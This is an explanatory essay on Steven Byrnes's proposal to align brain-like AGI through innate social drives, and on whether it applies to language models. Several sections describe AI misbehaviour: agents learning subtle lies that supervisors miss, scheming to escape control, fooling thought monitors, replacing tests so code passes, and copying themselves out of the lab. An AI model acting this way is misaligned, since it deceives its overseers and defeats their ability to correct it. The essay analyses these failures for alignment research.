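# Does alignment through innate drives apply to language models, or only to brain-like reinforcement learning agents?

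## How brains and language models come to behave as they do

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people would want them to. Much recent work deals with large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text. A smaller line of work is based on the brain. Its main advocate, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks human kindness rests on innate drives, which are built-in signals that make some things rewarding or painful before a person has learned anything. If researchers understood the drives behind compassion and the wish for approval well enough to write them as code, they could perhaps give a future AI something similar.

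If someone worked out the rule that makes people care about each other, Anthropic might be able to use it on Claude, and OpenAI on GPT, or it might work only on another kind of AI. That depends on where each kind of system gets its behaviour. This section starts with the kind of learning that Byrnes sees in the brain.

### A small agent that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a system learns, through trial and error, to collect a numerical score called reward. For example, the system might be a battery-powered household robot that can move between a hall, a kitchen with a charger, and a staircase it can fall down.

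The robot has a reward function, a few lines of code that return a number at each moment: +10 for docking at the charger, −20 for falling, and 0 for anything else. Its world model stores what it has learned about the consequences of its actions, such as that going straight on from the hall leads to the kitchen and going left leads to the stairs. Its value function estimates how much reward is still to come from each place. Its planner uses the world model to look ahead and picks the move with the best predicted reward and value. Learning and planning in this way is called model-based reinforcement learning. Researchers often call the value function the "critic" and the part that proposes actions the "actor".

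A programmer writes the reward function, but the robot has to learn its values from experience. The classic method is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the place the robot leaves, s′ is the place it reaches, and r is the reward it collects on the way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is a prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the old estimate implied.

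Suppose the hall has a value of 2 and the kitchen a value of 8, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot rolls from the hall into the kitchen and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2. Adding half of that to the old estimate raises the hall's value from 2 to 4.6. A second trip, with the kitchen's value unchanged, raises it to 5.9. The hall has gained value because it leads somewhere valuable, though it has never provided a reward. By the same process, a place three rooms from the charger would in time become worth heading for.

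Everything this robot ends up pursuing comes from its reward function. If the programmer swaps the two numbers, the same learning code produces a robot that heads for the stairs. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes (2026) gives the extreme case of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. He points out that if its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start pursuing a goal such as justice.

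### The brain as an agent of this kind

Byrnes thinks that the human brain runs a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), a chapter of his online series, divides the brain into two parts. One, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its signals are useless to the animal at first and improve with experience, much as an artificial neural network improves from random starting weights.

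The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth, and the genome specifies its circuits, which do particular jobs such as raising goosebumps in the cold or making a mouse run from an expanding dark shape overhead. These circuits also send rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately crude example, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex could run similar learning algorithms but learn very different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's brainstem rewards high social status.

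*Big picture of motivation*, a later chapter, matches parts of the brain to parts of the agent. The cortex produces thoughts, including plans, so it serves as both actor and world model. Part of the striatum serves as the critic, using past learning to guess how good the current thought is. The Steering Subsystem then accepts or overrides that guess. If a thought is judged good, it persists and can start to control the muscles; otherwise another thought replaces it. Someone who thinks "I'll go to the gym" and then "actually, what about the café?" is comparing two plans in turn. The override matters when past learning does not reflect the body's current state. For example, an animal may have learned to expect something nasty from a salty taste, but if it is short of salt, the Steering Subsystem can override that expectation and mark the prospect as good.

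Drives in this sense are different from goals, such as getting out of debt. The hypothalamus contains no concept of debt. That concept is somewhere in the Learning Subsystem, in neurons that the genome could not have picked out in advance, because they came to represent debt only through learning. A "compassion drive" would therefore be some innate circuitry that causes people, after years of learning, to find other people's welfare motivating, rather than the dictionary idea of compassion. Byrnes also holds that rewards in the brain depend partly on what the animal is thinking, and not only on what it does.

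He argues that general intelligence does not need the social drives. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can carry out elaborate plans, and can understand ethics well enough to pass a quiz on it, without feeling moved by it. He therefore worries about brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can work out for itself what it does not yet know, as people and societies do. A brain-like AGI would use the brain's main learning methods, but not necessarily its drives. Programmers could write any reward function into its source code, including a drive to raise a bank balance, and at present nobody knows how to write one that would produce compassion.

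Byrnes presents this account as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. The most openly contested part is the claim that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as roughly agreeing with him. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as disagreeing, because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. He also lists people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that a newborn's cortex already does useful things.

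Some of the evidence for learning from scratch comes from newborns. Blumberg and Adolph, in a 2023 paper that Byrnes cites, argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Byrnes concedes that infant studies are hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. He also argues from the cerebellum, where about 50 billion granule cells seem to have locally random connections. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and random wiring is useless until something learns to interpret its signals. This is evidence against a detailed innate blueprint. It is weaker evidence against coarse innate structure, but learning from scratch, as Byrnes defines it, already allows for an innate architecture and innate learning rules.

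Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning is the right description of motivation. SensorimotorAI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) reports a talk by Shenhav, who studies how people make decisions. He said that his lab's models work well on constrained laboratory tasks but run into fundamental obstacles with ordinary behaviour, such as driving while fiddling with the radio and talking to a child in the back seat. He doubted the reinforcement-learning account, suggested that the brain may not represent goals explicitly, and thought that it most likely has a single objective. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which calls Byrnes's synthesis "remarkable", leans towards multiple objectives. Its author has proposed since 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Byrnes uses "reinforcement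 learning" in a broad sense. A child who touches a hot stove avoids it afterwards and can foresee the burn, and he counts this as model-based reinforcement learning. He grants that the brain would not meet the narrower definitions in textbooks.

Some of these disputes matter more to his programme than others. If the cortex turned out to contain innate social knowledge, copying the drives alone into a blank learner might not reproduce human kindness, which would be a serious problem for him. Doubts about reinforcement learning in the brain are less of a problem for the engineering, because people can build an artificial agent around a reward function whether or not the brain has one. But those doubts would weaken the claim that humans are a working example of the method.

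### How a language model is made

Pretraining comes first and uses no reward. The model reads a vast amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.5 if the model gave the right token 60% and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. To produce text, the model draws a token from its own predictions, appends it, and repeats, so its predictions of what a person would write become its behavior. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), calls this the magical transmutation of observations into behavior, and stresses how foreign it is to brains. A pretrained model does not need a desire to act in order to produce the text it predicts. A person who watches a skateboarder, by contrast, learns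 to predict skateboarders, but whether they take up skateboarding depends on whether they want to, which may well depend on whether they admire or despise the skateboarder.

To turn this predictor into an assistant, engineers usually continue the same kind of training on example conversations, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. The engineers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They often add a KL penalty, a cost that rises as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Without some restraint of this sort, a model can start producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. So a language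 model is trained with a reward function that stands for human approval, but only after it has learned a large stock of human-like behaviour, whereas a child has drives from birth.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) finds a bare example: a program extracts the final number from the model's answer to a school maths problem, and gives 1 if it matches the known result and 0 if not. For code, the check is a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as the average of

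r(x, y) − β D_KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

where x is the problem, y the model's answer, r the 0 or 1, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The factor β sets the strength of the KL penalty. A popular algorithm for this, GRPO, has no learned value function. It samples several answers to one problem and compares each with the group. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right ones stand 0.75 above it and become more likely, and the wrong ones stand 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, the comparison teaches nothing, which is why *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes RLVR as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, finds sparse reward to be a particular problem in domains the model has not met before.

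A model trained this way has a reward function, as the household robot does, but it has no separate world model or planner, and under GRPO it has no critic. Any planning happens inside the single network or in the reasoning the model writes out.

### What current frontier models add

The leading models of late 2026 still go through this sequence, but with an added stage between pretraining and post-training called midtraining, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary pretraining uses short stretches of text and includes almost no examples of an AI agent carrying out a long task with tools. The midtraining recipe published by these NVIDIA researchers uses stretches of 256,000 tokens, for hundreds of billions of tokens in all. The data includes whole code repositories, pull requests, commit histories and build logs, with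 a small share of records of agents at work.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents the full development of a family of six open models, illustrates the scale of language model training. The developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining. For the largest model, they used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged the experts' weights into one model, and refined it with further supervised training.

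The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then describes post-training towards the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic also employs workers to choose between answers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, found no meaningful difference in the training summary for the 5.2 models, which followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research, but does not specify how much each contributed.

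Synthetic data complicates the contrast between imitation and reward. A model that learns to predict another model's text is still imitating, but reinforcement learning may have shaped that text. "It copies people" therefore describes a 2026 model less accurately than a 2022 one. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much less, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish how much of their training data is synthetic.

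### Two questions that people run together

Whether the rule for compassion could be used on Claude depends on whether language model training has a suitable place for a reward modelled on human drives, and whether the reward would have anything like the effect there that it has in a brain. Byrnes's rough test is that some of his work probably applies to a system if it is an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learner, and probably doesn't otherwise. He expects brain-like AGI to be more like MuZero than like language models in the ways that matter for safety.

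Byrnes thinks AGI will not be built from language models. In early 2026 he said that the models of the day fell "wildly, comically short" of being able, for example, to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human intervention. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI, which would work things out much better and faster than people do, in 5 to 25 years, though he is unsure of the estimate.

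One can accept either of these views and reject the other. Somebody who agrees that drive design does not apply to language models, but expects language models to reach AGI first, should conclude that the research will probably come too late or apply to the wrong kind of system. If parts of it would work in post-training, however, there is a reason to pursue it now, even if brain-like AGI never comes. The two views also depend on different evidence. A language model proving a famous theorem is relevant to which kind of system will reach AGI first, but does not show whether a compassion-like reward would change the model's motives. Training a model on such a reward could show a good deal about whether the method works, but almost nothing about who will build AGI or what kind of system it will be.

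More reinforcement learning could make language models more like brain-like agents. Byrnes views language models as mainly imitators, but allows that this may stop being true if developers scale up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) far enough. A language model that reached AGI this way would owe more of its behaviour to its reward function than today's models do, so the choice of reward function would matter more.

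## What aligning an AI through innate drives requires

Byrnes is trying to find code for a reward function that would make a brain-like AGI find kindness and norm-following rewarding in themselves, as most people do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he pictures the reward function as an empty slot in the source code. He thinks anything programmers now know how to put there would produce an AGI that tries to kill everyone.

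An AI might also be kind only because kindness benefits it, and Byrnes thinks that would be unsafe. Someone with no social drives can learn when kindness is useful by watching other people. They may then act kindly in the 95% of situations where it benefits them, but they have no motive to be kind in the other 5%. An AI's reward function would have to supply a motive to be kind in those situations too.

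Humans got their innate drives from evolution, and those drives then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is more pessimistic than Byrnes, often uses evolution as an analogy for how training an AI could go wrong. Byrnes expects AGI programmers to choose the drives themselves, which removes the evolutionary step, and he thinks this probably makes the problem easier. Few people work on how to design the drives, though. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

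### Choosing the goals or choosing the drives

*Two paths forward*, a chapter of Byrnes's online series, describes two possible goals for designers. To build what he calls a controlled AGI, they would decide what the system should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or do whatever its user asks. They would then use the reward function and interpretability (methods for reading what a network represents internally) to make it try to do that.

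To build a social-instinct AGI, designers would copy the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings, probably with some edits, and let the AGI's goals develop from there. If asked why it won't poison a river, they would point to drives that usually lead people to care about whoever drinks the water, whereas the designers of a controlled AGI would point to what their AGI is trying to do.

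Byrnes wants researchers to work on both social-instinct AGI and controlled AGI, and thinks designers could combine them, for example by giving a task-directed AGI some social drives as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour. He is somewhat more optimistic about social-instinct AGI, because humans show that such drives can exist, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known idea for controlling an AI, has the system infer what a person wants from how the person behaves. Byrnes, replying to readers of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, doubts that it would work for brain-like AGI. The designers would first need to find out which of the unlabelled variables in a learned world model, if any, represent a human or human values. He also suspects that algorithms compatible with this method would be much less powerful. Copying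 human drives involves the same labelling problem, but the brain has a solution to it that researchers could study.

The drives would not be enough by themselves. Byrnes's simplified formula is that suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals. The right upbringing has little effect on an animal without the drives to respond to it. When people new to the subject suggest raising the AGI in a loving family, as they often do, Byrnes answers that families have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end with somebody losing a limb.

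How much the upbringing would add is less clear. An AGI that keeps learning will eventually adapt to the real world, much as adults who move away from home drop habits their parents taught them. Byrnes therefore starts by assuming that an AGI's "childhood" can mostly be ignored, but he calls this oversimplified because an AGI may take irreversible actions early or modify its own code to make its childhood desires permanent.

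### Why a penalty for lying can teach concealment

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he puts nearly all existing reward functions in this class, including game scores and the reward model used in RLHF, which scores only the text a language model produces. He thinks a powerful agent trained on any of them would end up scheming, meaning it would pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control.

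Suppose an AI runs experiments and reports the results. It receives +1 for reporting a success, 0 for admitting a failure, and −10 if its supervisors discover that it lied. The supervisors catch 90% of its crude lies but only 2% of its subtle ones. After a failed experiment, the average reward for each kind of lie is:

crude lie: 0.10 × 1 − 0.90 × 10 = −8.9

subtle lie: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.78

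Honesty gets more reward on average than a crude lie but less than a subtle one, so training teaches the AI to lie subtly. If the programmers raised the penalty to −100, honesty would get more than either, but only until the AI found a kind of lie that supervisors catch less than about 1% of the time. The code penalises only the lies that get caught, though the programmers meant to penalise all of them, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn the difference.

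One response is for the supervisors to create fake opportunities to misbehave and punish the AI whenever it takes one. Byrnes compares this with guards catching and harshly punishing a prisoner after several escape attempts. The punishment teaches him which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free, so nobody would expect him to wait in his cell for the police if a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open.

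Unlike the prisoner, who wanted freedom before anyone punished him, an AI that gets its desires from reward might start with no desire for freedom. Byrnes's argument depends on the AI having broken rules successfully during training and learned that doing so brings reward. He thinks this will inevitably happen sometimes, because no supervisor catches everything. He does not estimate how many successes it would take to produce a general desire to break rules undetected, which is an empirical question.

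Byrnes also argues that training could produce an AI that follows the rules unless nobody will notice, even though "follow the rules" is a simpler strategy. Reinforcement learning can already handle exceptions of this kind. For example, a program playing Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. He concedes that his positive argument is not conclusive, because learning algorithms often miss the strategy that would earn the most reward, especially in a setting as complex as the real world.

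A non-behaviourist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. In the laboratory example, a program would monitor the AI's internal activity and apply the same penalty whenever it detected a plan to mislead, whether or not the supervisors found out. This might produce an AI that dislikes lying, but only if the monitoring is accurate. If it misses some forms of deceptive thinking, training will favour those forms, and the AI will learn to avoid detection in its thoughts as well, rather than to avoid lying.

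A reward is not necessarily safe just because it depends on the agent's thoughts. Some existing agents get a curiosity reward, which is non-behaviourist because it depends on what the agent finds new. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder.

He again bases his hope on how humans behave. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a series of buttons. One would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and nobody would ever know. He is sure he would refuse, because thinking about the aliens would feel bad to him even without a witness. An AI with a behaviourist reward would have no such feeling to deter it, and after enough undetected rule-breaking it would press the button. This is only a thought experiment, and people do sometimes harm distant strangers for small gains, but it shows that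 he wants a reward function that makes the thought of causing harm feel bad even when nobody would find out.

### Sympathy and approval

To copy the human solution, researchers would need to know how innate circuits can respond to a learned thought such as "my friend is sad". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out Byrnes's four-step hypothesis.

1. The brainstem contains crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, voices and gaits. When one of them fires, it switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
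2. A learning circuit, which he calls a short-term predictor, picks up which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. Those thoughts can later switch the signal on by themselves, even if nobody is there.
3. While the signal is on, the brain stops attending to its own body's feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents during that gap is probably its guess at what the other person feels.
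4. The hypothalamus and brainstem read the guess and turn it into a reward or a punishment.

The second step lets a thought bring a reward. In Byrnes's example, the genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that someone knows is nearby but can't see. The reward function itself responds to thoughts that resemble the original trigger, so the unease continues until the spider is gone. If only a visible spider felt bad, people would soon learn to relieve the unease by closing their eyes.

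A friend's suffering still feels bad in the same way when the friend is far away. Byrnes adds that the predictor for people learns only when people are present. Otherwise, long experience of ignoring absent friends without consequence would teach it that they don't matter.

Two further quantities affect the fourth step. One is whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy. The other is how important the person seems, which the brain tracks through a brief rise in physiological arousal. Byrnes gives no equation, but his description amounts to something like this:

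reward ≈ friendliness × importance × the other person's estimated feeling

If a friend (+1) of middling importance (0.5) is in distress (−6), multiplying the three numbers gives −3, an unpleasant feeling. The same distress in an equally important enemy (−1) gives +3, a pleasant one. He says the formula is too simple. He guesses that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of neurons that inhibit each other and have different effects, like the neurons for hunger and fullness.

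The results also differ according to whether the other person is thinking about oneself. *Social drives 1* (2025) names the four combinations.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

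Sympathy reward is the simpler of the two rewards that interest Byrnes for AI. Suppose a friend falls off a bicycle. Seeing the friend's pain is unpleasant, and helping brings relief. The value function learns from this, so the friend's recovery and the plans that lead to it start to seem good in advance. Over the years, the same process makes more abstract ideas appealing, such as the principle that nobody should suffer. But people tend to feel better after helping than they did before the accident, which relief alone would not explain. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to approval reward.

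The same circuit produces approval reward when the other person's feelings are about oneself. If someone brings Zoe good news and she looks up and smiles, they feel pleased too. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces three habits to such moments: seeking credit and avoiding blame, wanting people's admiration, and following norms. People follow the norms of those who seem important, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

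A person can also get a fainter version of the reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes would not be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. In his account, pride is the resulting feeling. This imagined approval is the part of approval reward that could keep someone honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes expects that, in the short term, Alice will feel some reluctance to break a norm even if she is certain Bob will never find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside will still feel nervous. But he also gives reasons to expect her to break the norm when she is confident of getting away with it.

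Byrnes also cares about pride because it attaches to what a person is doing and thinking now, so it does not directly lead to scheming. Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow, by contrast, is a consequentialist desire, meaning that it is about a future state of the world, and deceiving the friend may be a good way to satisfy it. Likewise, seizing power and handing it back much later could satisfy an AI that wanted people to end up in control of the world, but not one that wanted them to remain in control. Byrnes believes that a very capable AI will need some consequentialist desires, and hopes that it can also have desires of other kinds that restrain them.

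### Two ways for a reward function to fail

Alignment researchers call it specification gaming when the reward function gives reward for something the programmers did not want, or penalises something they did want. For example, a program that was losing at Tetris paused the game forever. An AI that earns points when its code passes a set of tests may replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

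Goal misgeneralisation arises when the value function disagrees with the reward function. An agent uses its value function to evaluate plans, but receives the reward only after it has acted. Training makes the two functions agree in familiar situations, but the agent can value a new kind of plan much more or less than its reward would justify.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug because taking it conflicts with their learned values, even though it would bring a large reward. Some people with an opioid addiction go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, so in a sense they edit their own reward function. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer would see that an AI agent able to do the same could disable the signals meant to guide it.

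If a model stops learning when it is released, its developers have to worry about misgeneralisation in every new situation, because nothing corrects the model's values afterwards. Byrnes thinks the problem is much narrower for an agent that never stops learning. If the household robot wrongly expects a newly built room to contain a charger, it goes in, finds nothing, and lowers its estimate. He sees two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as building another AGI, sending a copy of itself out of the laboratory, or permanently rewriting its own reward function, where the correction comes too late. The second is that the agent may deliberately avoid an experience, as the person who refuses the drug does, and so never receive the reward that would have changed its values.

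Byrnes calls generalisation irrelevant outside these two cases. That seems too strong unless "irreversible" covers every serious accident, because what a system learns from its first mistake doesn't help the people already harmed. The two cases also include the disasters he fears most. His argument helps show where misgeneralisation would be dangerous for a brain-like AGI, but it gives little reason to think such a system would be safe.

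Continuous correction also has a drawback, because the more closely the agent's values fit the reward function, the better the agent becomes at exploiting errors in it. If human feedback is part of the reward, an agent might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. Programmers could stop updating the values, but the agent would then keep whatever values it had at that point. The human predictor that learns only in the presence of people is a partial compromise, but Byrnes has no general solution. He also notes that the two categories become less useful once a reward depends on thoughts, because he defines specification gaming in terms of behaviour.

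### A short rule that may be hard to find

Byrnes guesses the part of the human reward function behind compassion and norm-following is equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of readable Python code. He thinks a good reward function for an AGI would look similar, rather than being a large trained network that scores behaviour as good or bad. Trained classifiers would have only a supporting role, such as recognising that a sound is probably a human voice.

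Byrnes models such a rule on hunger. A small group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes active when an animal needs food. According to *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another chapter of the series, these neurons produce the sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. A programmer could write most of these effects as a short list of instructions. Byrnes expects similar small circuits to underlie the wish for admiration, and cites rodent studies in which groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control innate social reactions.

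Even if he is right about the length, the rule may be hard to find. A hundred lines of code allow an enormous number of programs, and testing each one is slow because its effect appears only after an agent has learned under it for a long time. The line count also excludes the person detectors, short-term predictors and control over attention that the rule relies on. Engineers would have to rebuild these in a machine whose world model may look nothing like a human cortex.

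Nobody has yet identified the human circuits either. Byrnes says the neurons for "friend" and "enemy" are, to his knowledge, still unknown, and guesses that they are among the hundreds of small, unstudied groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. He is confident about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors, feels "pretty good" about his account of how people read others' feelings, and calls the specific social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. A researcher could test part of the scheme by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing which neurons it connects to, and studying those one by one. Until someone does, the main evidence for the account is that it fits everyday behaviour and what neuroscientists know about simpler drives.

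That fit is imperfect. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can admire a rival's courage or feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, which a simple switch between friend and enemy would not predict. In another discussion, Byrnes suggested that people quickly alternate between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are paying attention to. This could be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

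Another reader asked how approval reward could have started people punishing harmless breaches of fashion, since punishing someone wins approval only if people already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that the pattern could begin with ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters wanting different dinners, and then spread. His answer relies on a mechanism that turns friends into enemies, which he admits he has not worked out in detail.

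### Human drives also produce cruelty

An AI with a perfect copy of the human drives would also have their faults. Schadenfreude and provocation come from the same circuit as sympathy. Sympathy makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer, and a person can end that feeling by helping, but also by looking away or by starting to see the friend as an enemy, as unimportant, or as less than a person. Byrnes says the puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Sympathy also gives people some motive to relieve unhappiness against the sufferer's wishes, and he cites lobotomies as a historical example. Approval reward usually restrains such impulses, but it also leads to lying, flattery and jockeying for credit, and it tempts powerful people to surround themselves with flunkies.

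This weakens the human case as evidence. People show that innate drives can produce real concern for others, but also that these drives often fail under conditions an AGI would face, such as great power over people who cannot resist it. Averting one's gaze is a human version of the flaw in an imperfect thought monitor, which lets the agent avoid the penalty by changing what it thinks about while the harm continues.

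Designers could try to keep the good drives and remove the bad ones, most obviously by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend", which would eliminate schadenfreude and provocation. Byrnes thinks an AGI could stand up to bullies without spite, using sympathy for the victims and some planning. But the circuit works by having the brain briefly simulate what another person feels, so an AGI that had never felt spite might misread people who do. He reluctantly suggests that it may need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

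Every such edit, and every mistake in copying, makes the AGI less like the humans who are supposed to show that the method works. The AGI would also lack a human body and childhood, and might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain has neurons. Byrnes accepts that designers therefore could not argue that the AGI will behave well just because people often do. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which he describes as a whole textbook that nobody has written.

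### What kind of AI the method needs

Byrnes's rough test is whether a system is an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learner. This test combines several properties, and a system can have some without the others. His argument relies on five of them. He has not published them as a list of requirements, so the list below and the reasons given for each item are inferred from his account.

1. Reward builds most of the system's behaviour. A drive can shape an agent's desires from the beginning only if the desires come from reward. In a system that had already acquired its habits in some other way, the same reward would strengthen some habits and weaken others, and the result would depend heavily on what was there before.

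2. The designers write the reward. If they instead ran an automated search and kept whichever reward function produced the most capable agents, they would be in evolution's position, with an extra step between what they intended and what they got.

3. A separate value function learns from the reward. This is how a moment of distress at a friend's pain becomes a lasting wish for the friend's welfare, and how that wish affects plans before the agent acts. A system that only received a score for each finished output might learn to act as though it had the wish, but Byrnes's account gives no particular reason to expect the wish itself.

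4. The reward can depend on the system's thoughts. Programmers would have to find the internal activity that represents other people and their feelings, and pass it to the reward function while the system is thinking. The household robot could never have a sympathy reward, because its world model contains rooms and no people. A more capable system might represent people very well and still do so in a form that nobody can read reliably.

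5. Learning continues during use. An agent that stopped learning after training could still be sympathetic, so this condition is less strict than the others. But Byrnes's reason for thinking that most goal misgeneralisation corrects itself would no longer apply, and the designers would have to get the agent's values right for situations that neither they nor the agent had ever met.

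## How much of a language model's ability comes from imitating people

Designing an AI's drives works best if reward builds most of the AI's behaviour. Byrnes thinks reward builds most behaviour in brains but not in language models, which he says get about 99% of their competence from imitating people. But the 99% was a rough guess from mid-2025, and developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning since then.

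### Hearing a word and saying it

A person hears the word "apple" as a sound, but has to send commands to the larynx, tongue and lips to say it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes points out that there is no straightforward mechanical way to turn the sound into those commands. Someone whose brain predicts the next sound in a conversation still needs to find the movements that would produce it and have a reason to make them.

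A language model writes by drawing tokens from its own predictions. For this reason, Byrnes thinks in *Foom & Doom 2* that "hallucination", the usual name for inventions such as fake book titles, suits a pretrained model quite well, though critics often complain that "confabulation" would be more accurate. The model's output, he argues, is roughly its idea of what its input looks like.

People imitate each other too, but in his account they do it because they want to, and that desire always traces back to reward. Suppose someone sees Ahmed stand in a queue for a few minutes and get ice cream, and nobody minds. They learn that they could join the queue and what would happen if they did, but this makes them want to join only if they already like ice cream. Working out what Ahmed wants doesn't make them want it too, just as hunters and soldiers can work out what their targets are thinking and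 still kill them.

Byrnes expects an agent without social drives to see everybody this way. Most people also feel something when they see Ahmed, such as pity because he looks sad, or a sense that only losers would be in that queue. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate drives to fit in and follow norms. A brain-like AGI without those drives could read about every recorded act of kindness and learn only how kindness works, whereas a language model pretrained on the same records would become more likely to write kind things.

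The claim about people is hard to test because Byrnes allows the motive for imitating to be unconscious or indirect. If someone moves to Glasgow and slowly picks up the accent without being aware of wanting to, Byrnes could still attribute the change to a drive to fit in. His claim about language models doesn't depend on this, since it describes how the software works.

### The 99% in bits

Byrnes says that when a current language model produces an output that forms part of a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that people would produce that output in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, he says 99% of the explanation would be that the output belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out because of its past and present rewards.

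He backs up the figure with made-up numbers for a model's chance of writing a correct answer to a difficult proof problem. A convenient way to compare such chances is in bits, where each doubling of the chance counts as one bit:

bits = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

| Stage | Chance of success afterwards | Improvement | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times | 156.1 |
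| RLHF | 1% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 30 times | 4.9 |

The bits add up to about 164, and pretraining supplies 95% of them. That is a little below 99%, but Byrnes calls the numbers a guess. He also argues that post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. RLHF uses far less computing power than pretraining, often with a KL penalty, and RLVR uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates. He concludes that post-training mostly favours some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others and rarely creates new ones.

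The percentage depends heavily on the starting point, which has little practical importance. A program that picked 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing one particular proof. From that starting point, pretraining would supply 99.95% of the bits, most of them for things like spelling, grammar and mathematical notation.

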